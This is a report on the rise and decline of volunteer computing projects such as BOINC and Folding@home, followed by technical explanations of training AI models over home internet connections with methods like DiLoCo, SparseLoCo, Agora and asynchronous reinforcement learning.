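The project launched in May 1999. David Anderson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote most of the software. In *A brief history of BOINC*, Anderson (2022) recalls about a year of heavy press coverage, during which the number of volunteers passed a million. At one point they supplied more than 1,000 years of computer time per day, equivalent to about 365,000 computers running around the clock. The number of sign-ups therefore overstated the supply, but the supply was still very large for the time.

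Anderson then built BOINC, a platform on which any group of scientists could set up a volunteer project. When SETI@home moved to BOINC, its number of volunteers fell from roughly 600,000 to 300,000. The search was the same, but people left because they disliked the change and found the new program complicated.

About 50 projects have used BOINC. Anderson thinks participation leveled off around 2007 and then declined, but he kept no records, and the surviving counts are inconsistent. Guinness World Records' *Largest computing grid* lists about 528,000 active computers and 5.4 petaFLOP/s in August 2010 (one petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second). Seven months later, *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) gave 800,000 computers and 14 petaFLOP/s. BOINC is unlikely to have grown that fast if participation had already peaked, so the two counts probably used different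 methods.

Even with that uncertainty, the change since then is large:

| BOINC | March 2011 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 500,000 | 25,314 |
| Computers | 800,000 | 130,853 |
| Computers per volunteer | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Total speed | 14 petaFLOP/s | 15.2 petaFLOP/s |
| Speed per volunteer | 28 gigaFLOP/s | 601 gigaFLOP/s |

About 95% of BOINC's volunteers have left, but its total speed has hardly changed in 15 years, because computers are faster and the remaining volunteers are enthusiasts who now run several each. But its speed has fallen steeply relative to everyone else's computers, and it would now rank about 139th among the world's supercomputers.

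These figures are less reliable than they look. Anderson puts the number of computers at 60,000 and falling, less than half the count in the table. BOINC's website code estimates the speed by dividing the credit that projects grant in a day by 200 million. Credit is a score that volunteers earn for completed work, and Anderson, who designed the current formula for it, isn't sure the formula ever worked exactly as intended.

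Individual projects have the same gap between sign-ups and active users. About 1.38 million people have registered with Rosetta@home, which studies protein structure, but only 11,730 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, are active. About 47,000 people have signed up to GPUGRID, which runs molecular simulations on graphics cards. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* shows 1,754 active computers.

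SETI@home stopped sending out work on March 31, 2020, though it still had volunteers. Its scientists had processed all the data they needed for the time being and wanted to work on the results instead of managing volunteers' computers.

### World Community Grid

World Community Grid, which runs mostly medical research, shows how steady volunteers can be and how much they depend on whoever runs the servers. IBM built it in 2004. The Krembil Research Institute, part of a hospital network in Toronto, took it over in September 2021, according to UHN Foundation's *Community-based supercomputer coming to Krembil Research Institute* (2021). IBM's own history, *World Community Grid*, links the handover to a sharper focus on the costs and benefits of the company's humanitarian work.

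Recruitment has since slowed sharply. IBM counted about 806,000 volunteers by June 2022, an average of about 125 new ones per day since the start. World Community Grid's statistics page *By project* listed 819,837 in February 2026, an average of about ten new members per day since the IBM count.

Output held up much better. On one day in February 2026, volunteers supplied 496 years of processor time, compared with a daily average of 347 over the grid's whole life. Supplying 496 years in a day takes about 181,000 processor cores working nonstop. A modern home computer can have a dozen or more cores, so perhaps 15,000 machines would be enough, compared with the 7.7 million devices the grid has had in total.

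World Community Grid's *WCG Newsletter Nov 2024* (2024) thanks 599 volunteers who joined in 2004 and were still contributing 20 years later. Five of them had each supplied more than 800 years of processor time.

Contests add a modest amount of computing time. World Community Grid (2025) describes a 19-day challenge in memory of a student, in which 65 active teams produced over 600 years of processor time. That is about 32 years per day, roughly a fifteenth of what the whole grid produced on one day in February 2026.

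Even loyal volunteers can't contribute computing time when a project's servers are down. World Community Grid had to restore service in April 2026 after an interruption. Two smaller projects, SiDock@home and RakeSearch, went offline when both disks in a server failed, and their operators needed weeks to recover. A company that trains AI would have staff to handle such failures, but many volunteer projects have only a few people and a small research budget.

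### The surge of 2020

Folding@home has had the largest surge of any volunteer project. It started in October 2000 and simulates how proteins fold and move, which helps researchers find drugs. By January 2020 it was down to about 30,000 users. In March it began working on the coronavirus, just as millions of people were stuck at home, and its computing power multiplied within weeks.

Folding@home passed one exaFLOP/s (1,000 petaFLOP/s) in March and reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s on April 12. At the height of the surge, about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores were running its simulations. No supercomputer had yet reached an exaFLOP/s, and none officially did until 2022. *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing*, an undated talk abstract by Anderson, had correctly called volunteers a plausible near-term path to that speed, though Folding@home did not sustain it.

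By October 31, 2025, the project had fallen to 24.8 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its peak. The 2025 and peak figures are both converted to the speed ordinary processors would need to do the same work; the unconverted 2025 figure is 12.9 petaFLOP/s. The project had 17.9 petaFLOP/s in September 2013, so its computing power had grown only slightly in twelve years, despite faster chips. Rosetta@home also declined, on a smaller scale, from about 55,000 active computers in September 2020 to about 23,000 in its latest count.

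In March 2025, a volunteer called BobWilliams757 wrote in the Folding@home forum thread *Historical TFLOPS stats* that the project had mostly had 8,000 to 12,000 active users since the pandemic. A user needs to complete only one task per week to count as active, and the volunteer notes that many people use very old hardware. The surge doesn't seem to have increased the number of users for long, and the project now has fewer than before the pandemic if the two counts are comparable.

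Folding@home had received an earlier boost from Sony, which let PlayStation 3 owners run it on their consoles from March 2007. More than 15 million did, giving over 100 million hours in total, or only about seven hours each on average. Even so, about 40,000 consoles were enough to make Folding@home the first computing system to sustain a petaFLOP/s. The project lost this source of computing when Sony ended the service in November 2012.

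Sony also preinstalled BOINC on its laptops for a while and offered it to buyers through a single box on the setup screen. According to Anderson, this brought World Community Grid about 40,000 computers, which would be almost a third of all the machines on BOINC today. This suggests that one company with access to millions of devices can recruit more people than years of appeals, but the movement wants to depend less on big companies.

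### Who does most of the work

Active users also contribute very unequal amounts. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars and gravitational waves, ranks teams by recent credit in its *Top participants* list. The first-placed team has 19 members, and the second, with 5,838 members, earned about half as much credit. A team with one member is fourth, ahead of an Australian team with 1,489. Many members of large teams no longer contribute, so the difference between active participants is smaller than this, but a few dozen people with racks of graphics cards clearly contribute more than thousands of casual volunteers.

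Folding@home is similar. In the forum thread *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a team with about 40 active members reports ranking sixth or seventh in the whole project by daily output. Its top member had produced about 15% of the team's points that month. The team's output had dipped for a few days, and the scorekeeper hoped it would recover once a contest at another project ended. The same enthusiasts move their machines between projects, so adding up the projects' best days would count some machines twice.

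This concentration makes a training project easier to run, because it is much simpler to coordinate 40 people with fast, reliable hardware than 40,000 with old laptops. But losing a few of those 40 would hurt the project, and a network that depends on a few dozen wealthy hobbyists is not quite the broad public effort its supporters have in mind.

### Why people join and why they leave

People mostly say they join to help. In a survey of more than 400 active Folding@home participants, respondents said they wanted to contribute to research, and many had friends or relatives with the diseases the project studies. Many were men who worked with computers. Others enjoy building fast machines and competing for points, and the project's managers say these enthusiasts supply much more of the computing than everyone else. The survey covered only active participants, so it can't explain why others left.

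Anderson describes a small experiment on people who had not yet joined, in which David Toth, a computer scientist at Merrimack College, gave three groups of students different descriptions of BOINC. One emphasized science, another credit and competition, and the third community. All three worked about equally well. Roughly 5% of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and another 10 to 15% said they might.

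Anderson's 2011 slides put the number of PCs in the world at 1.5 billion. If 5% of their owners did what those students said they would, volunteer computing would have about 75 million PCs. BOINC had 800,000, or about 0.05% of the world's total. Most people had never heard of BOINC, and telling a professor you would volunteer is easier than leaving a computer on all night.

Anderson lists practical reasons why volunteers leave: a hot computer, a noisy fan, a higher electricity bill and at least the impression of a security risk. In the Folding@home thread, a longtime forum member called muziqaz says the pandemic volunteers were enthusiastic for the first month and "just ran away" when the power bills arrived. This is only one experienced person's impression. The explanation fits the timing less well for people who went back to work or lost interest as the emergency faded.

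Volunteers pay for the extra electricity their computers use, and that cost is larger than it used to be. When SETI@home started, many people left their computers on all day anyway, so running it added little to their bills. As one reader points out in *Does the world want BOINC?*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a modern computer uses only a few watts when idle, so running a volunteer project on it now adds more.

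A graphics card that draws 300 watts and runs all year uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours (0.3 kilowatts × 8,760 hours), roughly a quarter of what an average American home uses. That electricity costs $473 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the US household average in late 2025, or €762 at 29 euro cents, about the EU average in the first half of 2025. The rest of the computer adds to the bill, and so does air conditioning in summer, though in winter the heat may save a little on heating.

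Running a 300-watt graphics card for a year costs $473 in electricity at the American price, and few people would give that much to a research project without thinking about it. If all 280,000 graphics chips of the 2020 surge had been 300-watt cards and had kept running for a year, their owners would have paid about $132 million for electricity. That is an upper estimate, because many of the chips were smaller, but it is close to the total the leading decentralized training startups had raised by mid-2025.

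### Why Anderson thinks it failed

Anderson once expected volunteer computing to become a standard tool for all of science, alongside university clusters and commercial clouds. By 2017 he had concluded that it "has not approached its potential" (Anderson, 2017, *TBD*). His later history gives several reasons, which he calls theories.

Anderson blames his own design first. BOINC worked as a free market, in which every research group had to set up a server, adapt its software to different kinds of computer, build a website and find its own volunteers. This was supposed to make projects compete and advertise. But for scientists, it meant a lot of work with no guarantee of any computing in return. After the early years, only about one new project appeared per year. Vijay Pande, who founded Folding@home, considered switching to BOINC, and told Anderson that his technical staff thought "life is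 too short" for it.

In 2017, Anderson launched Science United as a remedy. Volunteers choose fields of science, and the system divides their computing among the projects, so a new project is sure to get a share from the start. BOINC Central lets scientists submit work through a website without running a server. He says he should have started with this model. The existing projects showed little interest when he proposed it, perhaps because they feared losing volunteers to newcomers.

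He also blames a lack of publicity. In his words, "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs." SETI@home got free publicity because newspapers and television were eager to cover a search for aliens. BOINC never found anyone who could repeat this. Folding@home's surge and the decline that followed are both good evidence for his explanation, since projects need continuing coverage to keep their volunteers.

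Anderson's last explanation is that companies, universities and funders had little reason to support volunteer computing, because it made nobody rich and could take business from cloud companies. An academic he knew was told that nobody would get tenure for working on it, and Anderson's own meetings at Microsoft, Amazon and Google came to nothing. This may explain why volunteer computing didn't recover, but it doesn't explain well why it stalled. Anderson dates the plateau to about 2007, when Amazon had been renting out computers by the hour for only about a year. Sony, IBM and Nvidia also helped volunteer projects a good deal.

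He also gives himself a C- as leader of the movement. He knows its history better than anyone, but nobody can test whether a better manager would have changed the outcome. The explanations that matter most for AI are the cost to volunteers and the need for constant attention, which would apply under any manager.

Several companies tried paying volunteers. Charity Engine calculated that an ordinary computer would earn its owner only a dollar or two per month, so it offered lottery tickets instead, with an occasional large prize. Gridcoin pays BOINC volunteers in its own cryptocurrency, and the Gridcoin team ranks second among teams on Einstein@Home. Anderson says both had limited success. The main obstacle was that customers for the computing power didn't want to send private data to strangers' homes.

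The payments were also too small to test the idea properly. Even a computer that draws only an extra 50 watts costs its owner about $6.50 per month in electricity at the American price, so a dollar or two does not cover it. Paying owners more than their electricity costs might attract many more people, as Bitcoin mining did. But somebody would have to fund the payments, and owners would leave when another network paid better.

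### Volunteers who trained a leading AI

Volunteers have already helped train some of the best AI in one narrow field, chess. At the end of 2017, Google's subsidiary DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the games, and it never released the program. Early in 2018, the programmer Gary Linscott started Leela Chess Zero, an open project to reproduce the method on volunteers' computers.

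By 2022 these computers had played more than 1.5 billion games, at about a million per day. At that rate, the volunteers needed about six weeks to match the 44 million games that DeepMind's AlphaZero had played in nine hours, but they could keep going for years. In May 2019, Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for chess programs, beating the reigning champion Stockfish by 53.5 points to 46.5. It won again in 2020.

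Stockfish has since regained the lead, partly by learning from positions that the Leela project had made available. Like Leela, it relies on donated computers, which its developers use to test their changes. No company has had much reason to compete with either program, because there is little money in playing chess better than a program that already beats every human. There is more money in building better language models.

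David Wu developed the Go program KataGo with computers from his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. In 2019 Wu reported that it had overtaken Facebook's program, ELF OpenGo, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Facebook had used thousands for two weeks. Volunteers have generated games for KataGo since about the end of 2020, after Wu's better methods had closed the gap with Facebook. KataGo is far stronger than any human professional in normal play, although researchers have found unusual strategies that beat it.

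Chess and Go suit volunteers because of how the programs learn:

1. A central server publishes the current neural network, which is small enough for a home computer.
2. Each volunteer's computer downloads it and plays complete games against itself, without contacting any other volunteer.
3. The computer sends back a small file for each game, with the moves, the result and the program's analysis.
4. The organizers' own machines use the games to calculate gradients and improve the network, then publish the new version.

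The volunteers do almost all of the computing, but they only run the network (inference) and never have to calculate or exchange gradients. If someone switches off their computer in the middle of a game, the project loses one game out of a million that day. A slow computer plays fewer games, and even a game from a slightly outdated network is useful.

Pre-training a language model doesn't divide up like this. The text already exists, so volunteers don't need to play games to produce training data, and most of the work is calculating gradients, which the machines have to keep combining. Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to chess, but each machine still has to hold a model that may be far too large for it.

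BOINC was also designed for tasks that don't depend on each other, and it often gives the same task to two people to check the result. Jaspal Subhlok at the University of Houston spent several years on Volpex, a system for running tightly linked calculations on home computers despite their different speeds and random failures. It worked in a limited setting, but according to Anderson nobody ever used it in practice.

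This makes a surge of volunteers much more valuable for some kinds of AI work than for others. An organizer can hand out chess games to a million newcomers and keep whatever they finish before they lose interest, but a months-long pre-training run has to rely on the machines that will still be there near the end. Judging by past projects, that means planning around thousands or tens of thousands of committed people, many with several machines each, and treating anyone who joins because of news coverage as extra help.

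## How to train a model over slow connections

Most volunteers have only a home internet connection, and ordinary training is hopeless over one. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), a typical upload speed for a home. At every step, each machine has to send its gradient and receive the combined one:

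2 × 671 billion numbers × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mb/s ≈ 8 days

A run like DeepSeek-V3's has about 235,000 steps, so these exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange to ten minutes or less would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

Researchers have found several ways to train a model over slow connections. Machines can exchange updates less often, or shrink each update before sending it. They can also hold different parts of the model and send each other only intermediate results. In reinforcement learning, most machines can spend their time generating text and send back very little data.

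### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each participant train its own full copy of the model for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything. A participant can be one machine or a group of machines in one place. With k participants and shared parameters θ, a round works like this:

1. Every participant copies θ and takes its own portion of the training data.
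2. Participant i takes H ordinary training steps on its copy (the inner steps) and ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. It calculates its pseudo-gradient, θ − θᵢ, which is the total change over those H steps with the sign reversed.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. They all make the same outer update, v ← μv + Δ and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv), and start the next round from the new θ.

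The term v is momentum, a running total of earlier updates in which older ones count for less. It pushes the model further in directions that recur across successive rounds, and the constants μ (often 0.9) and η control how strongly. If the last step subtracted only Δ, the new model would be the average of all the copies, which Douillard and colleagues found worked poorly.

With H = 500, the participants exchange data once every 500 steps, so traffic falls by a factor of 500. That would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten.

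Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same total computing but sent 500 times as much data. A run that made all its updates one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The comparison with data parallelism probably overstates DiLoCo's advantage, because the ordinary run used batches eight times the normal size, and later experiments at Google found that ordinary training works poorly with oversized batches.

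Even less frequent exchanges did little harm. With one exchange every 1,000 steps, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with one every 50.

### What extra copies cost

Averaging copies that have drifted apart loses some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model size and number of copies. The table shows the change in the model's error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

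| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Error falls very slowly as computing increases, so making up even a 1% difference takes a lot more computing. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that training needs 1.5 times as much computing with eight copies and six times as much with 10,000.

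A different extrapolation gives a higher number. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their tuned DiLoCo runs, with N parameters and M copies:

error ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel out the effect of M, the model must be larger by a factor of M^0.118 (0.0116 ÷ 0.0985 ≈ 0.118). The amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so the computing grows by the square of that factor, M^0.236. Training with eight copies therefore takes about 1.6 times as much computing, close to Epoch AI's figure, but training with 10,000 takes almost 9 times as much.

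The penalty might also turn out smaller, because it shrinks as models grow. The curves Charles and colleagues fitted for four copies of the model imply that DiLoCo would overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, but in the actual runs it was still slightly behind at 10 billion. They predicted the settings for those larger runs instead of tuning them, so better tuning might close the gap.

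When Douillard and colleagues trained 64 copies of their small model instead of 8, they used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A model that small may have had little left to gain from more text, but the result shows that extra participants do not always help much.

The 500-fold saving and the 1.5-fold penalty come from different experiments, so combining them would also be wrong. Charles and colleagues measured the penalty with exchanges every 30 steps. They found that error rises when exchanges are less frequent, though it rises less for larger models.

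Simulations suggest that DiLoCo alone suits linked data centers better than homes. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, ordinary training needs a connection of about 324 gigabits per second (Gb/s) between sites to keep the chips busy half the time. DiLoCo reduces that to 1.7 Gb/s when sites exchange updates every 300 steps, but that is still almost 30 times a typical home upload speed.

### SparseLoCo: making each update smaller

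SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model, keeps DiLoCo's rounds but compresses the pseudo-gradients heavily. Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, so each participant sends only the largest ones, in a very rough form, and saves the rest for later. *Covenant-72B* sets out the procedure for participant r, who keeps a running record eᵣ of everything not yet sent:

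1. Calculate the pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
2. Add what is left over from earlier rounds, slightly reduced: βeᵣ + Δᵣ, with β = 0.95.
3. Keep the largest values and round them: sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ)). This is what the participant sends.
4. Record what is still missing: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ.
5. Average the messages from all R participants and update the model: θ ← θ − α(1/R) Σ sᵣ.

Top-k selection works on blocks of 4,096 values. From each block, the participant keeps only the 64 values furthest from zero.

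Q stands for quantization, which means storing numbers less precisely. Two bits can distinguish only four levels. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, describes how to choose them. The participant divides the range of values into four equal bins, replaces each value with the average of its bin, and sends a short table of the four averages with the message.

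The record eᵣ, called error feedback, keeps small but persistent changes from disappearing. Suppose one parameter needs to change by 0.3 in every round, but only changes above 1 make it into the top 64. The stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then 0.856, then 1.113, so the participant sends it in the fourth round. The changes add up to 1.2 by then, but the stored amount is slightly smaller because β is below 1. *Covenant-72B* says error feedback avoids "information loss", which is only approximately right, since a change held back for 14 rounds loses about half its size.

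The receiver also needs to know where in the block each value belongs. Twelve bits are enough to number 4,096 positions, since 2¹² = 4,096. A cleverer code could manage with about 7.4 bits per position, but Covenant AI found that it took too much extra processing. For each block, the sums are:

- Without compression: 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- With SparseLoCo: 64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

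This is a 146-fold reduction. Participants in Covenant AI's run also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

The arithmetic is certain, but the effect of compression on a large model's quality is not. The main experiments in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* used eight workers and a model with 512 million parameters, and the largest model had 2 billion. *Covenant-72B* reports that SparseLoCo does better than uncompressed DiLoCo. At 72 billion parameters, however, Covenant AI had no otherwise identical run with ordinary training to compare against, so nobody knows how much compression reduced the model's quality.

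### What connection a peer needed

Covenant AI's model has 72.7 billion parameters, so an uncompressed update would be 291 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to about 2 gigabytes. *Covenant-72B* reports that each round took 20 minutes of computing and then an average of 70 seconds of communication, with each node limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

These figures are inconsistent. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and everyone downloaded everyone else's update. Downloading seventeen 2-gigabyte updates, or about 270 gigabits, takes nine minutes at 500 Mb/s. Uploading one update at 110 Mb/s takes almost two and a half minutes, twice the reported time for the whole exchange.

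One possible explanation is that the limit applied to each graphics chip. Every participant had at least eight, and eight times the bandwidth would cut the download to 68 seconds. But *Covenant-72B* states the limit only per node. Confusing megabits with megabytes would also produce a factor of eight, and the paper doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right. A smaller test that it cites, with 8 billion parameters and 15 participants, has a similar mismatch if it used the same compression. The downloads should have taken about 52 seconds, but the reported communication time is 12 seconds.

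If the 70-second figure is correct, a participant needed to download at about 4 Gb/s. Some homes can get that speed, but it is more typical of a server room, as are eight B200 chips. If the 500 Mb/s figure is correct, downloads would have taken nine minutes and left the chips idle for about a third of the time, not the 5.5% that the paper reports.

Downloads would also become a problem with many more participants. Each participant downloads a separate update from every other participant, so with 1,000 participants, each would have to download 2 terabytes per round, which takes over an hour even at 4 Gb/s. A server could average the updates and send out one result, but participants choose different positions to update, so the average would have far fewer zeros and compress less well.

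SparseLoCo makes Epoch AI's original example seem much less impractical. Each update to the 671-billion-parameter model would be about 18 gigabytes, and training would take about 7,800 rounds. Sending one update at 60 Mb/s and receiving 17 at 500 Mb/s would take roughly two hours per round, or a little under two years in total. That is too slow, but faster connections could cut it to a few months. Nobody has tried this, and every participant would need enough memory for the whole model.

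### Splitting the model between home computers

That memory requirement rules out most home machines. At 16 bits per number, the parameters of Covenant AI's model take up 145 gigabytes, before the extra data that training needs. Pluralis accepted graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory for its 8.6-billion-parameter model, because each machine had to hold only part of it.

Pluralis's system, Agora, builds on SWARM, a method Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023. Both split the model into stages, as Protocol Learning requires, and put copies of each stage on several machines. A piece of text passes through one machine per stage. Each machine runs its layers and passes on the intermediate results, called activations. The last stage calculates the error, and the corrections travel back through the stages in reverse order. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, keeps the machines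 busy because different pieces of text can be at different stages at the same time.

Activations are much smaller than the full model, but they have to cross the internet for every piece of text. Pluralis's model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits at every boundary between stages. Sending that much data at 200 Mb/s takes more than three seconds. The home machines needed only about 0.28 seconds to process a passage, so they would have spent most of their time waiting.

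SWARM reduces this traffic by storing activations in 8 bits. Avraham and colleagues cut it 100-fold with Agora, which changes the model itself. Their language model keeps a list of 5,120 numbers for each token, and each layer adds something to those numbers. Agora forces all of these additions to be mixtures of the same fixed patterns, of which there are about 51. The sender therefore only has to transmit the amount of each pattern for each token, and the receiver can rebuild all 5,120 numbers. The sender transmits (X − P − T)U, where X is the activations, P and T are parts that both sides already have, and the columns of U are the patterns. The receiver multiplies by the transpose of U and adds P and T back.

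Nothing is lost in transmission, because the model can't produce anything outside those patterns. This restriction makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the roughly 12 billion that an unrestricted version of the same design would have. Avraham and colleagues found that a restricted model with about a billion parameters learned as well as a centralized reference over 10,000 steps. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model, the centralized reference had the same restriction, so the comparison shows the effect of training over the internet but not the effect of the restriction.

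### Averaging a little at a time

Machines that hold the same stage also need to keep their copies similar. Pluralis's previous system did this by exchanging compressed gradients, but a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, so every machine had to wait for the exchange to finish. Weights change slowly, so an average of them is still useful a few steps later.

In Agora, the machines therefore average weights instead of gradients. Every 20 steps, the copies of a stage average 5% of their weights in the background while training continues. They take a different 5% each time, so every weight is averaged once every 400 steps. A round came only about every 17 minutes, and in each one a contributor had to send about 1,450 megabits, which takes about seven seconds at 200 Mb/s.

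By the time an average arrives, the machine has trained further, and simply overwriting its weights would erase that progress. It makes a correction instead:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the round began)

Snapshots from the run showed that the copies drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved, so Avraham and colleagues suggest that more frequent averaging might have helped. They also chose not to add machines to the slowest stage, because the extra copies would have increased the drift and slowed learning by more than the added speed could make up for. Extra copies are thus a problem for pipeline networks as they are for DiLoCo, but a milder one for the same number of machines, since 10,000 machines training a model with 100 stages hold only 100 copies of it.

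Agora required a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Above that speed, extra bandwidth didn't increase the amount of work a machine did. Delay seemed to matter more. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have slower graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor might have to send and receive between 113 and 186 Mb/s at worst, depending on the number format. Many homes can download that fast, but the typical upload speed, which Epoch AI puts at 60 Mb/s, is well below that range.

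### Routing around machines that disappear

In a fixed pipeline, one missing machine stops the whole run. SWARM lets each machine choose where to send its activations. If the receiver doesn't finish in time, the sender tries another machine that holds the same stage.

This works while text moves forward through the stages. But if a machine crashes while corrections are traveling back, SWARM has to process the same text again from the beginning, as Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go With The Flow*. Their alternative connects the last working machine before the break to the first one after it, through machines with spare capacity. It also plans routes to reduce delays across the network, whereas each machine in SWARM picks only its own best next step. In tests with machines in ten locations and frequent crashes, it cut training time by up to 45% compared with SWARM.

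Agora leaves routing to separate programs called trainers, which don't need a graphics card. A trainer sends each passage to a machine in the first stage, collects the activations and forwards them to the next stage. It gives faster machines more work and skips those that fail. Because the trainer keeps a copy of the activations, a machine doesn't need to store anything about a passage between the forward and backward passes.

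The backward pass still has to go to the machine that ran the forward pass whenever possible. Different copies of a stage have slightly different weights, so a correction calculated on another copy is slightly wrong. In a test with a billion-parameter model, sending the backward pass to randomly chosen copies left the error about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps. For comparison, the final error of Pluralis's large model was 2.41.

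New machines can also disrupt training, because their part of the model is out of date by the time they finish downloading it. In Agora, a new machine spends 400 steps only receiving averaged weights. It then processes text for another 100 steps before its own weights are included in the average. A machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds shuts itself down.

Avraham and colleagues deliberately broke the averaging in a billion-parameter run to test how much failure the system could tolerate. Learning slowed sharply when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. In another test, training still worked when some machines processed ten times as much text as others.

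This is good evidence that training can survive a lot of churn, but Pluralis protected the most sensitive parts of the system. It ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, leaving only the middle stages to contributors, and only its machines calculated the averages. A network without dependable machines in those roles might be much more fragile.

Agora processed 63% as much text per unit of the chips' rated speed as a standard training program did on a cluster of H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same throughput. DiLoCo's penalty of 1.5 measures how much less the model learns from the same amount of computing, and a system can have both penalties.

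### Why larger models are easier to split

Pipeline training suits slow connections better as models grow, because the machines exchange less data for each unit of computing. A model of width d represents each token with d numbers. Each layer mostly multiplies these numbers by tables of roughly d × d weights, so the computing grows with d², but only d numbers per token have to cross to the next stage. If the width doubles, traffic doubles and computing quadruples, so each unit of computing needs half as much bandwidth. The SWARM paper calls this the square-cube law.

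Avraham and colleagues extend the argument to the whole system. If a stage has L layers and activations are compressed by a factor of c, then:

computing ÷ traffic is proportional to L × d × c

Putting more layers on each machine therefore helps too. The fixed delay of each trip across the internet also matters less when the machine has more work to do in the meantime. Background averaging becomes no easier or harder, because a larger stage has more weights to exchange but also more time to exchange them during each step.

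This result is derived, and Pluralis has not tested it on a model larger than its own. Home graphics cards have limited memory, so a bigger model will usually need more stages, and each passage will have to make more trips. Newcomers will also take longer to download a larger stage. The argument also assumes that chip speeds stay the same. If graphics cards improve faster than home internet connections, they will finish their work sooner and need more bandwidth to avoid sitting idle.

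### Reinforcement learning with slightly old models

Reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem because most of the chip time goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, which are only text and so are quick to send. Generating these attempts takes longer than using them to update the model because a chip produces one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time.

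In the simplest version, everyone would have to download the new model after each update before writing anything else. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes this wait:

1. Training machines publish a version of the model.
2. Other machines download it, generate attempts and send back the text.
3. The training machines update the model with whatever attempts have arrived, and publish the new version.
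4. The other machines carry on with the old version until they have downloaded the new one. They are often two to five updates behind.

The training machines have to run the old attempts through the current model before calculating the update. This adds some computation but no extra communication.

Each machine downloads far more data than it uploads. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is a 64-gigabyte download, which takes about 17 minutes at 500 Mb/s. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only a few tens of kilobytes of text. This suits home connections, which usually download much faster than they upload. A machine that drops out loses only its current attempts, much as a volunteer's machine that drops out of Leela Chess Zero loses only its unfinished game.

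Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on attempts from more than 800 nodes. It discarded every group in which all the attempts scored the same, since such a group doesn't show which attempts to prefer. Discarding these groups meant generating more attempts for each update, and the generating machines ended up supplying four times as much computing as the training machines.

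The training machines still have to exchange gradients, so they need fast connections or one of the methods above. A 64-gigabyte model is also too big for an ordinary home graphics card. Several home machines could share the model by splitting it into stages, as Prime Intellect did in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data.

### Which savings have been measured

| Method | Measured | Extrapolated |
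|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 500 times less traffic with 8 copies of a small model; the penalty for up to 8 copies at 2.4 billion parameters and 4 at 10 billion | Six to nine times the computing for 10,000 copies |
| SparseLoCo | Good results against other methods in tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters; a finished 72-billion-parameter model | Little loss of quality at 72 billion parameters; use with hundreds of participants |
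| Agora | 63% of a data center's throughput at 8.6 billion parameters | Lower bandwidth needs per unit of computing in larger models |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Four-fifths of the computing spread over generating machines, at 32 billion parameters | The same division of work for much larger models |

Epoch AI expects large further gains from combining methods. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained with only two, exchanging updates every 100 steps and storing them in 8 bits. If the updates used 4 bits and included only a quarter of the values, the same connections could in theory handle a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs more text, so the training run could use 64 times as much computing. The Streaming DiLoCo variant sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, which Epoch AI thinks could double the model's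 size again.

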